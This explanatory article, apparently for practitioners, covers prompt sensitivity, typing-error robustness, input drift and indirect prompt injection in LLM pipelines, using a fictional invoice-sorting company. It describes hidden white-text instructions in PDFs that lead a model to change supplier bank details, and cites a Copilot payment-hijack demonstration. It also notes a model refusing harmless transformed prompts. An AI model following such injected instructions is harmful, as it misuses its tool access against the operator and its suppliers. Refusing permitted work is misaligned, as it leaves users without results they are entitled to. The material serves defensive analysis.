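# Adversarial manipulation and input drift in LLM pipelines, and when to use an alternative model

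## What is an LLM pipeline, and how can its inputs go wrong?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a passage of text. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents or fill in forms. An LLM pipeline is a system that gathers text, feeds it to an LLM and passes the output to people or other software. Organisations use these pipelines to sort mail, screen job applications and answer customers, and many let the output trigger actions, such as sending a message or changing a record.

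The operator (the organisation that runs the pipeline) controls only part of the input text. Customers, suppliers and strangers write the rest. Small differences in their wording can change the output, and a few of them will write documents to steer it deliberately. Next year's inputs may also differ from anything the operator tested. An operator that cannot tolerate these failures can restrict what the LLM can do, or give the task to an alternative model: another LLM, a trained classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into fixed categories), a statistical model, a set of rules or a person.

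### From e-mail to action

For example, a company might receive 10,000 supplier e-mails and invoices a month and use an LLM to sort them into eight queues: new invoices, credit notes, payment reminders, disputed invoices, delivery queries, contract questions, changes to supplier details, and everything else. The LLM can also change a supplier's payment details in the company's records, so that a supplier who switches banks does not have to wait for a clerk.

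The company is fictional, but some real products are fairly similar. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes software that watches a mailbox, extracts the text of PDF invoices, looks up the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice. It handles at most 100 e-mails a day. It has less freedom than the fictional company gives its LLM because it only produces drafts, which a person must approve before posting, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*.

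A message to the fictional company goes through seven steps. Some are external interfaces, points where the pipeline takes in content the operator does not control or acts on outside systems.

1. Collection. A program fetches new messages and attachments from the mailbox. This is an external interface, and a wide one, since anybody who knows the address can write to it. For its own product Microsoft recommends keeping the monitored mailbox internal, so that employees see each invoice before the software does.
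2. Text extraction. The model needs text, and the attachments are PDFs or scans. One program reads the text stored inside a PDF; another performs optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters in an image. No new outsider gets in at this point, but errors do, and the colour, size and position of the words are often lost.
3. Retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a document store and gives the model what it finds before the model answers. Here the store holds contracts, payment rules and past correspondence with each supplier. It is an external interface wherever outsiders wrote some of the documents, and the past correspondence certainly qualifies.
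4. Prompt assembly. The company has a prompt template: fixed instructions into which the software inserts each new input. The template lists the eight queues and explains when to change payment details. Below that the software pastes the e-mail, the extracted invoice and the retrieved documents.
5. Model output. The LLM processes the assembled prompt and writes a queue name, or a request to change a record. If an outside provider hosts the model, this is an external interface too, and the provider can alter the model without the company touching anything.
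6. Parsing. Ordinary software reads the output and converts it into something other programs can use.
7. Tool call. A tool is a function that the pipeline makes available to the model, in this case one that writes a new account number into a supplier's record. The model only requests the call; ordinary software carries it out. This external interface works in both directions, because the tool's result usually goes back to the model as more text.

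In the last two steps, the pipeline acts on text. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a generic architecture in which the model sits between incoming text and the databases, programming interfaces and tools behind it. The model's output may become a database query, a web page or the arguments of a function. Conventional software then processes that output, often with no record of who wrote the original text. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for the way later stages accept what earlier stages produce without checking it independently. For example, developers tend to treat OCR output as neutral, although it contains whatever the document's author put there. When an account number reaches the seventh step, it is impossible to tell from the number alone whether it came from the company's files or from a stranger's attachment.

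### Tokens, and why everything arrives as one sequence

A token is the unit, a word or part of a word, in which a language model reads and writes text. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Spaces are part of the tokens, and capitals matter, so "Red" and "red" can be different tokens. Each token has a number, and the model calculates with those numbers.

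A misspelling that a person barely notices can give the model a different set of numbers. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), for example, "young" is a single token, while "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". Scanning causes the same problem, because one wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *TokSuite* (2025) includes both typing errors, such as "doctro" for "doctor", and OCR errors, such as the letter O read as a zero. Models often recover the intended meaning from the surrounding text, but the different numbers may still change the output.

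Tokens also explain how an outsider's words come to sit beside the operator's. A chat program displays separate messages from separate speakers, but the model receives no such separate objects. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, software converts the list of messages into one sequence of tokens, often with control tokens that mark where a message begins and which role it has. If the sequence so far is $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the model computes

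$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n),$$

the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The company's instructions are some of those $t$'s and the supplier's invoice is some of the others. The formula has no separate slot for text with authority.

OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format of its gpt-oss models, includes an example in which a user asks about the weather. The developer's instructions and list of functions come first, followed by the user's question. The model writes a request for the weather function, with a city name as its argument, and then a control token that signals the surrounding software to stop generating and run the function. The software appends the result to the sequence and submits the whole sequence again, and the model continues from there. A single task can therefore involve several passes, and each pass may bring in new outside text.

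The format ranks messages by role, so when instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models give priority to system messages, then to those of the developer, the user, the assistant (the model's own earlier output) and finally the tools. But the model applies this ranking as it produces its output, and it can do so wrongly. The ranking also depends on where the operator puts each piece of text. If the fictional company's template pastes an invoice into the user's message, the invoice gets the rank of a user, even though the person who wrote it doesn't use the system. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that beneath the labels there is "only ever 'next token'", and concludes that complete separation of instructions from data may never be possible in an LLM.

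### One invoice, three failures

Suppose a paper merchant e-mails the company an invoice that is three weeks late for payment. The right queue is payment reminders.

The merchant's clerk accidentally types "ovredue" for "overdue", and the LLM now puts the message among the new invoices, where it waits another thirty days. A human reader would hardly notice the typo. This is a failure of robustness to small changes in the input, in which a change in wording or spelling alters the output even though the meaning stays the same. When the change is in the wording or format of the prompt, including the company's own template, the failure is called prompt sensitivity.

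Now suppose that someone has added an instruction to the PDF, in white letters on the white page, to send the merchant's payments to a new bank account. An employee who opens the file sees an ordinary invoice. A program that reads the PDF's stored text extracts the white line along with the rest (OCR, which works from the image of the page, would probably miss it). The LLM requests the tool call, and the merchant's next payment goes to a thief. This is indirect prompt injection, in which content that the model processes contains instructions from someone with no authority over the system. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) bases its definition on that mismatch of authority and involves three parties: a user with a legitimate task (here, the accounts department), the system working for that user, and an outside source that the system consults. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the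 user and types the instruction.

A year later the merchant buys new accounting software, which lays out invoices differently and replaces the word "overdue" with a status code in a corner of the page. The template and the tests were written for the old layout, and reminders begin to land in the wrong queue. This is an example of drift, in which something changes over time and a pipeline that passed its tests stops performing as it did in them. Here the inputs changed, but the correct answers or the model can also change.

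Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts such breakdowns by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in the input and context, or in the surrounding system and its tools. Injected instructions and unfamiliar inputs both belong to the input and context. This distinction helps in finding the cause, because a company that sees only a wrong queue will be inclined to blame the model's reasoning. The harm an error does depends on what the company allows the output to do through its tools. A misplaced reminder wastes some time and loses some goodwill, but the company can lose a whole payment if the output is allowed to change a bank account.

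The bank account is a realistic target. Microsoft (2026) documented a fraud campaign that sent firms detailed, partly personalised false invoices for a software subscription. Payment was to go by bank transfer to accounts that the fraudsters controlled. The invoices were meant to fool people and needed no hidden text. An LLM can also pass on false bank details. Fortune (2024) reported a demonstration by the security researcher Michael Bargury in which an e-mail presented an attacker's bank details as those of a trusted company. An employee who asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant for the company's details could then get the attacker's. Zenity Labs says that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now has a case study on hijacking payments in this way. Bargury's demonstration was not an actual theft, and an employee still had to make the payment, but the fictional company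 has removed the employee from that step.

### Accident and attack

The risks from the typing error and the white text have to be calculated differently, even though in both cases a small change to a document leads to a wrong output.

Suppose accidental errors send 1% of a company's 10,000 monthly messages to the wrong queue, or about 100 a month. If the errors are independent, the monthly count will stay between roughly 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. The company can estimate the rate from a sample, hire someone to handle the misrouted messages, and decide whether the saving is worth it. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a supplier whose software misspells a word will misspell it on every invoice. Even then, nobody is directing the errors at the largest payments.

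An attacker does. Write $x_d$ for a message $x$ after a change $d$, $f(x_d)$ for what the pipeline does with it, and $L$ for the resulting cost. With accidents, the company faces an average over the changes that ordinary life produces, with distribution $D$. With an attacker, it faces the worst case over the set $S$ of changes that the attacker is able to make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\,[L(f(x_d))] \qquad \text{against} \qquad \max_{d \in S} L(f(x_d)).$$

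An LLM pipeline's average error can be tiny even when its worst error is ruinous. Testing it on thousands of honest e-mails helps estimate the average but gives almost no information about the worst case. Remedies that work by averaging are also much less effective against an attacker. Running the model three times and taking the majority answer removes some random variation, but white text hidden in an e-mail is present in all three runs and can mislead the model each time.

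Real attackers search for the worst case over repeated attempts. The security company TrendAI describes a fraud against human staff in which someone posing as a supplier's contact first asked about some 20 genuine unpaid invoices, then proposed a move from cheques to electronic payment, then supplied the forms that the staff requested. The fraudster needed 11 e-mail exchanges over three weeks to redirect the payments. Repeated attempts against an LLM can be much faster. *Input threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends limiting how often anyone can query a model, because many attacks depend on trial and error. Such limits help less if the attacker can practise on the same model, or a similar one, elsewhere. The hardest opponent to plan for is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the attack after each failure.

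Two measures keep these cases apart. The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes between two versions of the same input or prompt. For $N$ items, with $x_i$ and $x_i'$ as the two versions of item $i$,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of items with } f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')}{N}.$$

A flip can correct an answer as well as spoil one. If a new template corrects 300 of the 10,000 messages and spoils 300 others, the flip rate is 6% but accuracy doesn't change. Reporting only accuracy would hide the 600 messages that now go somewhere else. Vinay points out that an LLM can give different answers to an identical prompt, so some flips would happen even if nothing changed. A careful test therefore also runs the unchanged version twice and reports the flip rate between those two runs.

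The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and it means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 1%, this is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and about 63% for a hundred. Actual attempts are seldom independent, so the chance of success is higher than the formula gives if the attacker learns from each failure, and lower if the attacker keeps sending the same text to a model that always answers it the same way.

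The attacker's goal must also be stated, because it determines what counts as success. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) counts an attack as successful when the model responds to the injected instruction instead of treating it as part of the data. The thief who wrote the white text succeeds only if the account number in the company's records changes. If the LLM requests that change and a clerk refuses it, the attack has succeeded by the paper's standard but failed by the thief's.

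## How much do small changes in wording or spelling alter the output?

Accidental changes are easier to study than attacks because a tester can reword or misspell a prompt and count how many outputs change, though the figure depends heavily on what the tester counts.

### Three measures of sensitivity

Suppose a tester runs $k$ templates that mean the same thing on the same $N$ items, and template $j$ gets a share $A_j$ of them right. Researchers use three main measures of how much the template matters:

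- The spread is the gap between the best and worst templates, $\max_j A_j - \min_j A_j$. One bad template can make it large.
- The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a template's accuracy and the average accuracy $\bar{A}$, or $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_j (A_j - \bar{A})^2}$.
- Item-by-item agreement is the share of items on which every template gives the same result, whether right or wrong.

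Spread and standard deviation compare averages, so, like accuracy, they miss flips between correct and incorrect answers that cancel out. For example, two prompts that are each 90% accurate on 100 items differ in correctness on 20 items if prompt A fails on items 1 to 10 and prompt B fails on items 11 to 20, but on none if both fail on the same ten.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, estimated how much the averages hide. For each item, Sadrieh took the gap between the best and worst templates for that item, then averaged these gaps. The comparison figure was the gap between the best and worst templates over the whole dataset:

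$$\text{hidden share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap over the whole dataset}}{\text{average gap per item}}.$$

For prompts A and B, the average gap per item is 0.2 but the overall gap is 0, so the hidden share is 100%. Sadrieh found an average hidden share of 54% across 11 test datasets and four models. On average, then, more than half of the variation came from templates that suited some items and not others, and ranking the templates from best to worst cannot show this.

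### Flaw or artefact?

Early studies suggested that LLMs were extremely sensitive to small changes in prompts. Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting, such as separators, capitals and spaces, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, according to Sadrieh. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) evaluated over 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks. They found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so wording could determine which model appeared better. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In a study by Cao and colleagues that Sadrieh cites, the standard deviation was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model than for the 7-billion-parameter one.

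Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this variation came from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each, and scored the same tasks in two ways.

For multiple-choice questions, the older method was log-likelihood scoring, which counts the option that the model rates most probable as the next piece of text as its choice, without reading any written response. This works badly if the template leads the model to begin with "The answer is", because the bare option letters then all have low probabilities and their ranking may mean little. In the alternative method, a second LLM received the question, the correct answer and the model's written response, and judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

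On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation between rankings from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation.

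I think this is right about average accuracy, but their own human check shows that individual results still move.

Annotators marked 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. For only 73% of the questions were the answers all correct or all incorrect across the templates. The figure was 88% on the factual questions of SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Random sampling is unlikely to have caused the differences, because Hua and colleagues set the models to always pick the most likely token.

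The other 27% includes questions on which only one of the 12 templates differed from the rest, so it overstates the effect of swapping one template for another. Two randomly chosen templates would differ in correctness on about 4.5% of all questions if the templates split 11 to 1 on every question in that 27%, and on about 15% if they split 6 to 6. If the fictional company's mail behaves similarly, switching between two equally accurate templates would change the outcome for roughly 450 to 1,500 of its 10,000 monthly messages.

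Sadrieh's 54% is also open to Hua and colleagues' objection. Sadrieh's main score measures an answer's word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words scores lower. The variation shrank when Sadrieh scored the models by log-likelihood instead, although Sadrieh argues that this method hides changes in what a model would write.

### When software reads the answer

A benchmark that rejects a correct answer because of its phrasing mismeasures the model, but in a pipeline the same rejection is a real failure. Suppose the fictional company's parser accepts only the eight exact queue names, and a new template leads the LLM to write "Payment reminder (second notice)". A judge model would accept that answer, but the parser finds no match, so the message ends up in an error log or the catch-all queue. If the company instead picks the queue by comparing the probabilities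 of the eight names, it is using the scoring method under which Gemma-2's accuracy varied by 65 points.

Better parsing can remove much of this problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a parser that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equivalent. Its results were about as stable as the judge's. Sorting mail into eight queues is much simpler to handle, since the software can accept small variations in a queue's name or restrict the LLM to the eight permitted outputs. Restricting the outputs guarantees a valid queue name, but the LLM can still choose the wrong queue.

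Recent models still produce malformed output. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked 25 models to return one label from a short list and parsed the replies strictly. When the task was to pick the more relevant of two passages, 22% of a Claude Sonnet model's replies were malformed, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash produced no malformed replies. Operators have to test the model, template and parser together, because changing any of them can break a combination that used to work.

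### Are the judges sensitive too?

If a judge model removes the apparent sensitivity of other models, its own sensitivity to wording matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this on 880 items from datasets with human labels. Each judge received the same item under two instructions with the same meaning, such as to check whether a statement is "factually correct" and to check whether it is "accurate".

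As a baseline, the researchers also repeated one of the instructions word for word, then subtracted:

$$\Delta = \text{agreement across two wordings} - \text{agreement across identical wordings}.$$

A negative $\Delta$ means rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does. Averaged over the judges, the loss was 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from one to five, 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Seven of the 25 judges came from one vendor and probably share training data, so the researchers treated each vendor's models as related. After that adjustment, only coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded the 2-point loss they had set as practically meaningful.

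Recent models show the same pattern:

| Judge | Coherence, same wording | Coherence, reworded | Factuality, same wording | Factuality, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.4% | 83.2% | 99.2% | 94.8% |

A five-point scale gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent answers than a yes-or-no question does, but coherence still had the largest loss when the researchers collapsed the scale to two values. A small $\Delta$ can occur because agreement was already low. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5 points on coherence, but its answers matched on just 67% of items even when the wording was identical. The researchers excluded such cases from their averages.

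Some of the measured loss could reflect real differences in meaning between the paired instructions, because no independent raters confirmed that the 40 pairs ask for the same judgement. Bellibatlu and colleagues did check the labels and polarity of the templates automatically, after withdrawing an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one template had reversed the meaning of the answers.

These results don't overturn the findings of Hua and colleagues, whose judges only had to compare each output with a supplied correct answer. Their scores barely changed when GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, and human annotators largely agreed with the verdicts. The risk is greater when an operator asks a judge to rate quality on a scale without a reference answer. If the operator rewords the judge's instructions halfway through the year, any resulting change in scores could be mistaken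 for a change in the pipeline.

### Typing errors

Unlike paraphrases, which use ordinary words, typing errors produce strings that a model may rarely have seen. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of change: replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, swapping two adjacent letters, and inserting fillers such as "um". The letter errors affected 5% to 30% of words, with one character altered in each.

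The main experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), physical common sense (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). With errors in 10% of words, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when letters were replaced by neighbouring keys and to 56.9% when letters were swapped. With fillers, its accuracy was 84.0%.

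An e-mail with 20 misspellings in 200 words, a rate of 10%, would be unusually careless. At the lowest error rate in the study, 5% of words, the four models' scores on the passage questions fell by an average of about 5 points when letters were replaced by neighbouring keys and 3 points when letters were swapped. Sorting mail is probably more like answering questions about a passage than doing arithmetic, but the study didn't test mail sorting, and its errors were generated by a program rather than made by real typists.

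Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with errors in 10% of words. Neighbouring-key errors lowered its average accuracy from 0.908 to 0.815 without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before the answer), and from 0.905 to 0.758 with reasoning set to high. Swapped letters lowered it less, to 0.858 and 0.818 respectively.

The finding that reasoning made things worse is surprising, and the evidence for it is thin. The sample was 100 items per benchmark, or 400 per condition. Both drops are too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error. But the difference between them is 5.4 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the samples are treated as independent. Results on individual benchmarks are noisier still. For example, without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 3 points higher on HellaSwag after the letters were swapped.

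Some of the lost accuracy may come from typos that change the problem itself, rather than from a weakness in the model. In a separate analysis of arithmetic problems that the open models had solved on clean text, swapped characters made 77% of the answers wrong when an error hit a number and 33% when it didn't. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84, which changes the correct answer. If a supplier makes that mistake on an invoice, a human clerk may be misled as well.

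*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for GPT-5.4. The study applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Some reversed the letters of every word, mixed two problems together or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while two of the open models lost about half their accuracy.

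Differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Golikov and colleagues used reversible transformations, which preserve all the information, and the prompt usually explained how to decode the text. They also ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. A typing error, by contrast, comes with no explanation and can permanently erase a digit. Still, several of the transformations break almost every word into unfamiliar tokens, so GPT-5.4 can evidently work around broken tokens when it is given the decoding rule and can reason long enough to apply it. Zhu and colleagues' claim that reasoning cannot compensate for such damage therefore seems too general.

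Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused the transformed prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the strange text as an attack, but they did not test this. In a pipeline, a refusal has the same immediate effect as a malformed answer because the parser receives no queue name. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the later Claude Opus 4.7 by varying the wording of instructions but not the spelling, so their results don't show whether this behaviour has changed.

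### Why a few letters can matter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to token fragmentation, the splitting of a familiar word into unusual pieces. These pieces give the model different numbers and also change its attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next calculation. In the four open models, the fragments' share of the attention was often larger than their share of the text.

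A misspelled prompt also contains more tokens, so the researchers ran a control to separate fragmentation from length. They used 500 arithmetic problems and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Change to the prompt | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 0.000 | 0.694 |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 0.686 |
| Neutral extra words | 62 | 0.010 | 0.662 |
| Neighbouring keys | 62 | 0.080 | 0.642 |
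| Swapped letters | 62 | 0.079 | 0.682 |

The last row doesn't fit the explanation. Swapped letters fragmented the text as much as neighbouring-key typos did, yet accuracy was higher than with neutral extra words and almost the same as with clean text. The 2-point difference between neutral words and neighbouring-key typos is within sampling error for 500 problems. In the main experiment, the same model at the same error rate scored only 0.518 with neighbouring-key typos and 0.420 with swapped letters, so it is hard to put much weight on this control.

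Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the awkward row and rely instead on a larger analysis of 4,160 examples that the models had answered correctly on clean text, in which an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer. However, fragmentation can't fully explain the errors. Simulated OCR errors fragmented the text more than typing errors did, but they lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on arithmetic only from 95% to 91%, while swapped letters lowered it to 79%. The researchers attribute this to OCR errors producing pieces that the model has seen before, which is plausible, but they tested only 100 problems.

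Zhu and colleagues tested arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, misspelling words in either that sentence or the relevant text. Errors in the relevant text lowered scores by 21 points, while errors in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The harm seems to depend on whether the model can recover the damaged information from elsewhere. For example, "ovredue" is less harmful in an e-mail that also mentions a second reminder and a missed deadline than in one where it is the only sign that a payment is late.

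Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more general account that covers paraphrases as well. A model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, or vector, and transforms it layer by layer. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the correct next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a complicated function near a point by a straight line with the same slope:

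$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1 - h_0).$$

The gradient, $\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)$, describes how steeply the log probability changes as the vector moves. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

$$\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert,$$

the steepness multiplied by the distance between the two vectors. If this product is 0.1, rewording can change the probability by a factor of at most about 1.1. If it is 3, the limit is a factor of about 20.

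Liu and Chu found that, in the language models they examined, the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning move further apart as the model processes them. In Llama3.2-3B the distance grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of gradient and distance still rose. In a comparison on Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by formatting errors and then paraphrases. Forcing the two vectors to coincide at a chosen layer reduced sensitivity, which supports the idea that the distance causes it.

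This account is limited because a large upper bound allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one, and a straight-line approximation becomes less reliable as the distance grows. Liu and Chu's models also had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in most commercial products have.

The margin between the LLM's top two labels helps to explain why a rewording affects some items and not others. Suppose the LLM assigns "payment reminders" a log probability $m$ higher than "new invoices", and a rewording moves each log probability by at most $\varepsilon$. The order cannot change if $2\varepsilon < m$. A clear reminder has a large margin and keeps its label, but a tiny shift can flip a borderline message. Different rewordings may flip different sets of borderline messages.

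### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to choose one template and keep using it. This removes variation in the operator's own wording at no running cost, but suppliers' wording will still vary. The operator also has to choose a template separately for each model, because Voronov and colleagues (2024), whom Hua and colleagues cite, found no format that was consistently best across models.

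Zhu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from spell-checking the input to correct typing errors. With Llama-3.1-8B, spell-checking recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to hitting neighbouring keys on the passage questions, but it made the damage from swapped letters slightly worse. The 30% recovery amounts to only three more correct answers, because the test had 100 items and the typing errors had reduced the number of correct answers by 10. The experiment is too small to show whether spell-checking is mildly helpful or mildly harmful.

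Letting the model correct the text itself was much riskier. Accuracy on the passage questions fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. A larger model proofread better and recovered the whole loss from neighbouring-key typos on the passage questions, but it made no difference in the other three conditions. Invoices contain many strings that a corrector could wrongly change, such as company names, product codes and account numbers. If the company corrects spelling at all, it should keep the original text and take those fields from it.

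Another option is to ask the same question in several wordings and take the majority answer. If three templates each failed independently on 10% of items, a majority vote would fail on only 2.8%. Real templates are much less independent. In Hua and colleagues' human check, all 12 templates were right or all 12 were wrong on 73% of questions, so voting could not have changed the outcome there. On the rest, the majority could still be wrong. Voting with three templates also triples the number of model runs and, as with hidden text, does little about a supplier's typing error. The disagreements may be more useful than the vote, because they identify borderline messages that a clerk could check.

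Sadrieh tried to remove the sensitivity to phrasing during training. The usual approach is to train the model on many phrasings of the same task and average the resulting adjustments. Sadrieh found that these adjustments often conflict. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the adjustment's size. One of Sadrieh's methods, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest adjustments, finds the direction with the larger total adjustment for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction.

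On two models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, this method and a close variant roughly halved the variation per item on kinds of task absent from training. On two 8-billion-parameter models the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and suspects that LoRA interferes with the merging. The larger models were also considerably steadier under every training method. Mixing many phrasings into the training data gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but did not reliably reduce the variation per item.

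A company that rents its LLM from a provider usually can't retrain it this way. A company that can retrain its model should check accuracy as well as consistency. When Sadrieh examined six especially unstable questions, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

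## How do deliberately altered documents steer the output?

Unlike a typing error, a deliberate alteration pushes the output in a direction that someone chose. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document, plant a document where the retrieval step will later find it, or write misleading content that contains no instruction. Attackers can combine these methods. For example, a planted e-mail may contain either an instruction or just a false account number. The distinction still matters because a safeguard against one method may not work against another.

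### Hidden instructions

The white text in the paper merchant's invoice works because people and software read different versions of the same file. Howard (2026) explains in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* that a PDF contains directions for drawing a page and also text that software can extract separately, and nothing guarantees that the two match. E-mails have the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that the security company Barracuda often found instructions in comments in an e-mail's code, in text made invisible by styling, in encoded data and in zero-width characters.

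Like every other line in the prompt, the white line shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, and the attack works if it shifts them far enough. The attacker needs to hide the line only if a person might look at the invoice, since black text would work just as well on the LLM.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in databases. SQL is a language in which software sends commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up suppliers by pasting whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then add a command of their own, and the database will run it. This is SQL injection, and it has been around for nearly 30 years. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately:

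`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

Whatever the visitor types, the database treats it only as a name to look up.

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that LLMs have no equivalent. Let $c$ be the operator's instructions and $v$ the outsider's text, and let $\oplus$ mean joining two pieces of text:

$$\text{database: } \mathrm{run}(\mathrm{parse}(c),\, v) \qquad\qquad \text{LLM: } f(c \oplus v).$$

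In the database, the untrusted input $v$ cannot affect $\mathrm{parse}(c)$, the step that determines what the command $c$ means. An LLM has no such protected step, so $v$ can affect how the model uses $c$. Developers can label the untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, but David C describes both as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one.

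David C therefore prefers to think of the LLM as a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. The thief doesn't have permission to edit supplier records, but the LLM does, and the white text gets it to use that permission on the thief's behalf. In conventional software, engineers can fix such a flaw by making the program check whose authority lies behind each request. That check is hard to make with an LLM, because the request carries no reliable record of whose words produced it. David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy".

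### Can training solve the problem?

Developers can train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, and some models already resist crude attacks well. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy tested this resistance at the job site Indeed by inserting ten manipulative passages into CVs and having five OpenAI models rate the candidates against employers' criteria. An attack counted as successful if it significantly reduced the share of criteria for which the model found no evidence in the CV. That happened in 52% of tests with gpt-4.1-mini but in under 1% with o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers.

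The lack of a boundary inside the model therefore doesn't mean that attacks usually work. People also receive instructions and information in the same stream of words, and an accounts clerk doesn't follow every instruction that arrives in a letter. But the comparison between the two models is limited evidence about training, because they differ in more than their resistance to injection. The ten passages were also fixed in advance, so no attacker revised them after a failure. A parameterised query blocks even injected SQL that nobody has thought of yet, whereas training only makes a model less likely to follow the kinds of text its developers anticipated.

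Training also has to teach the model which text to ignore, and Howard's experiment suggests that such text can be hard to define. Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five questions and an optional challenge. The second version also had invisible text, including a sixth algebra problem, a request for the AI to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. Howard gave each version to the AI assistants Claude and Codex and asked for a complete answer sheet.

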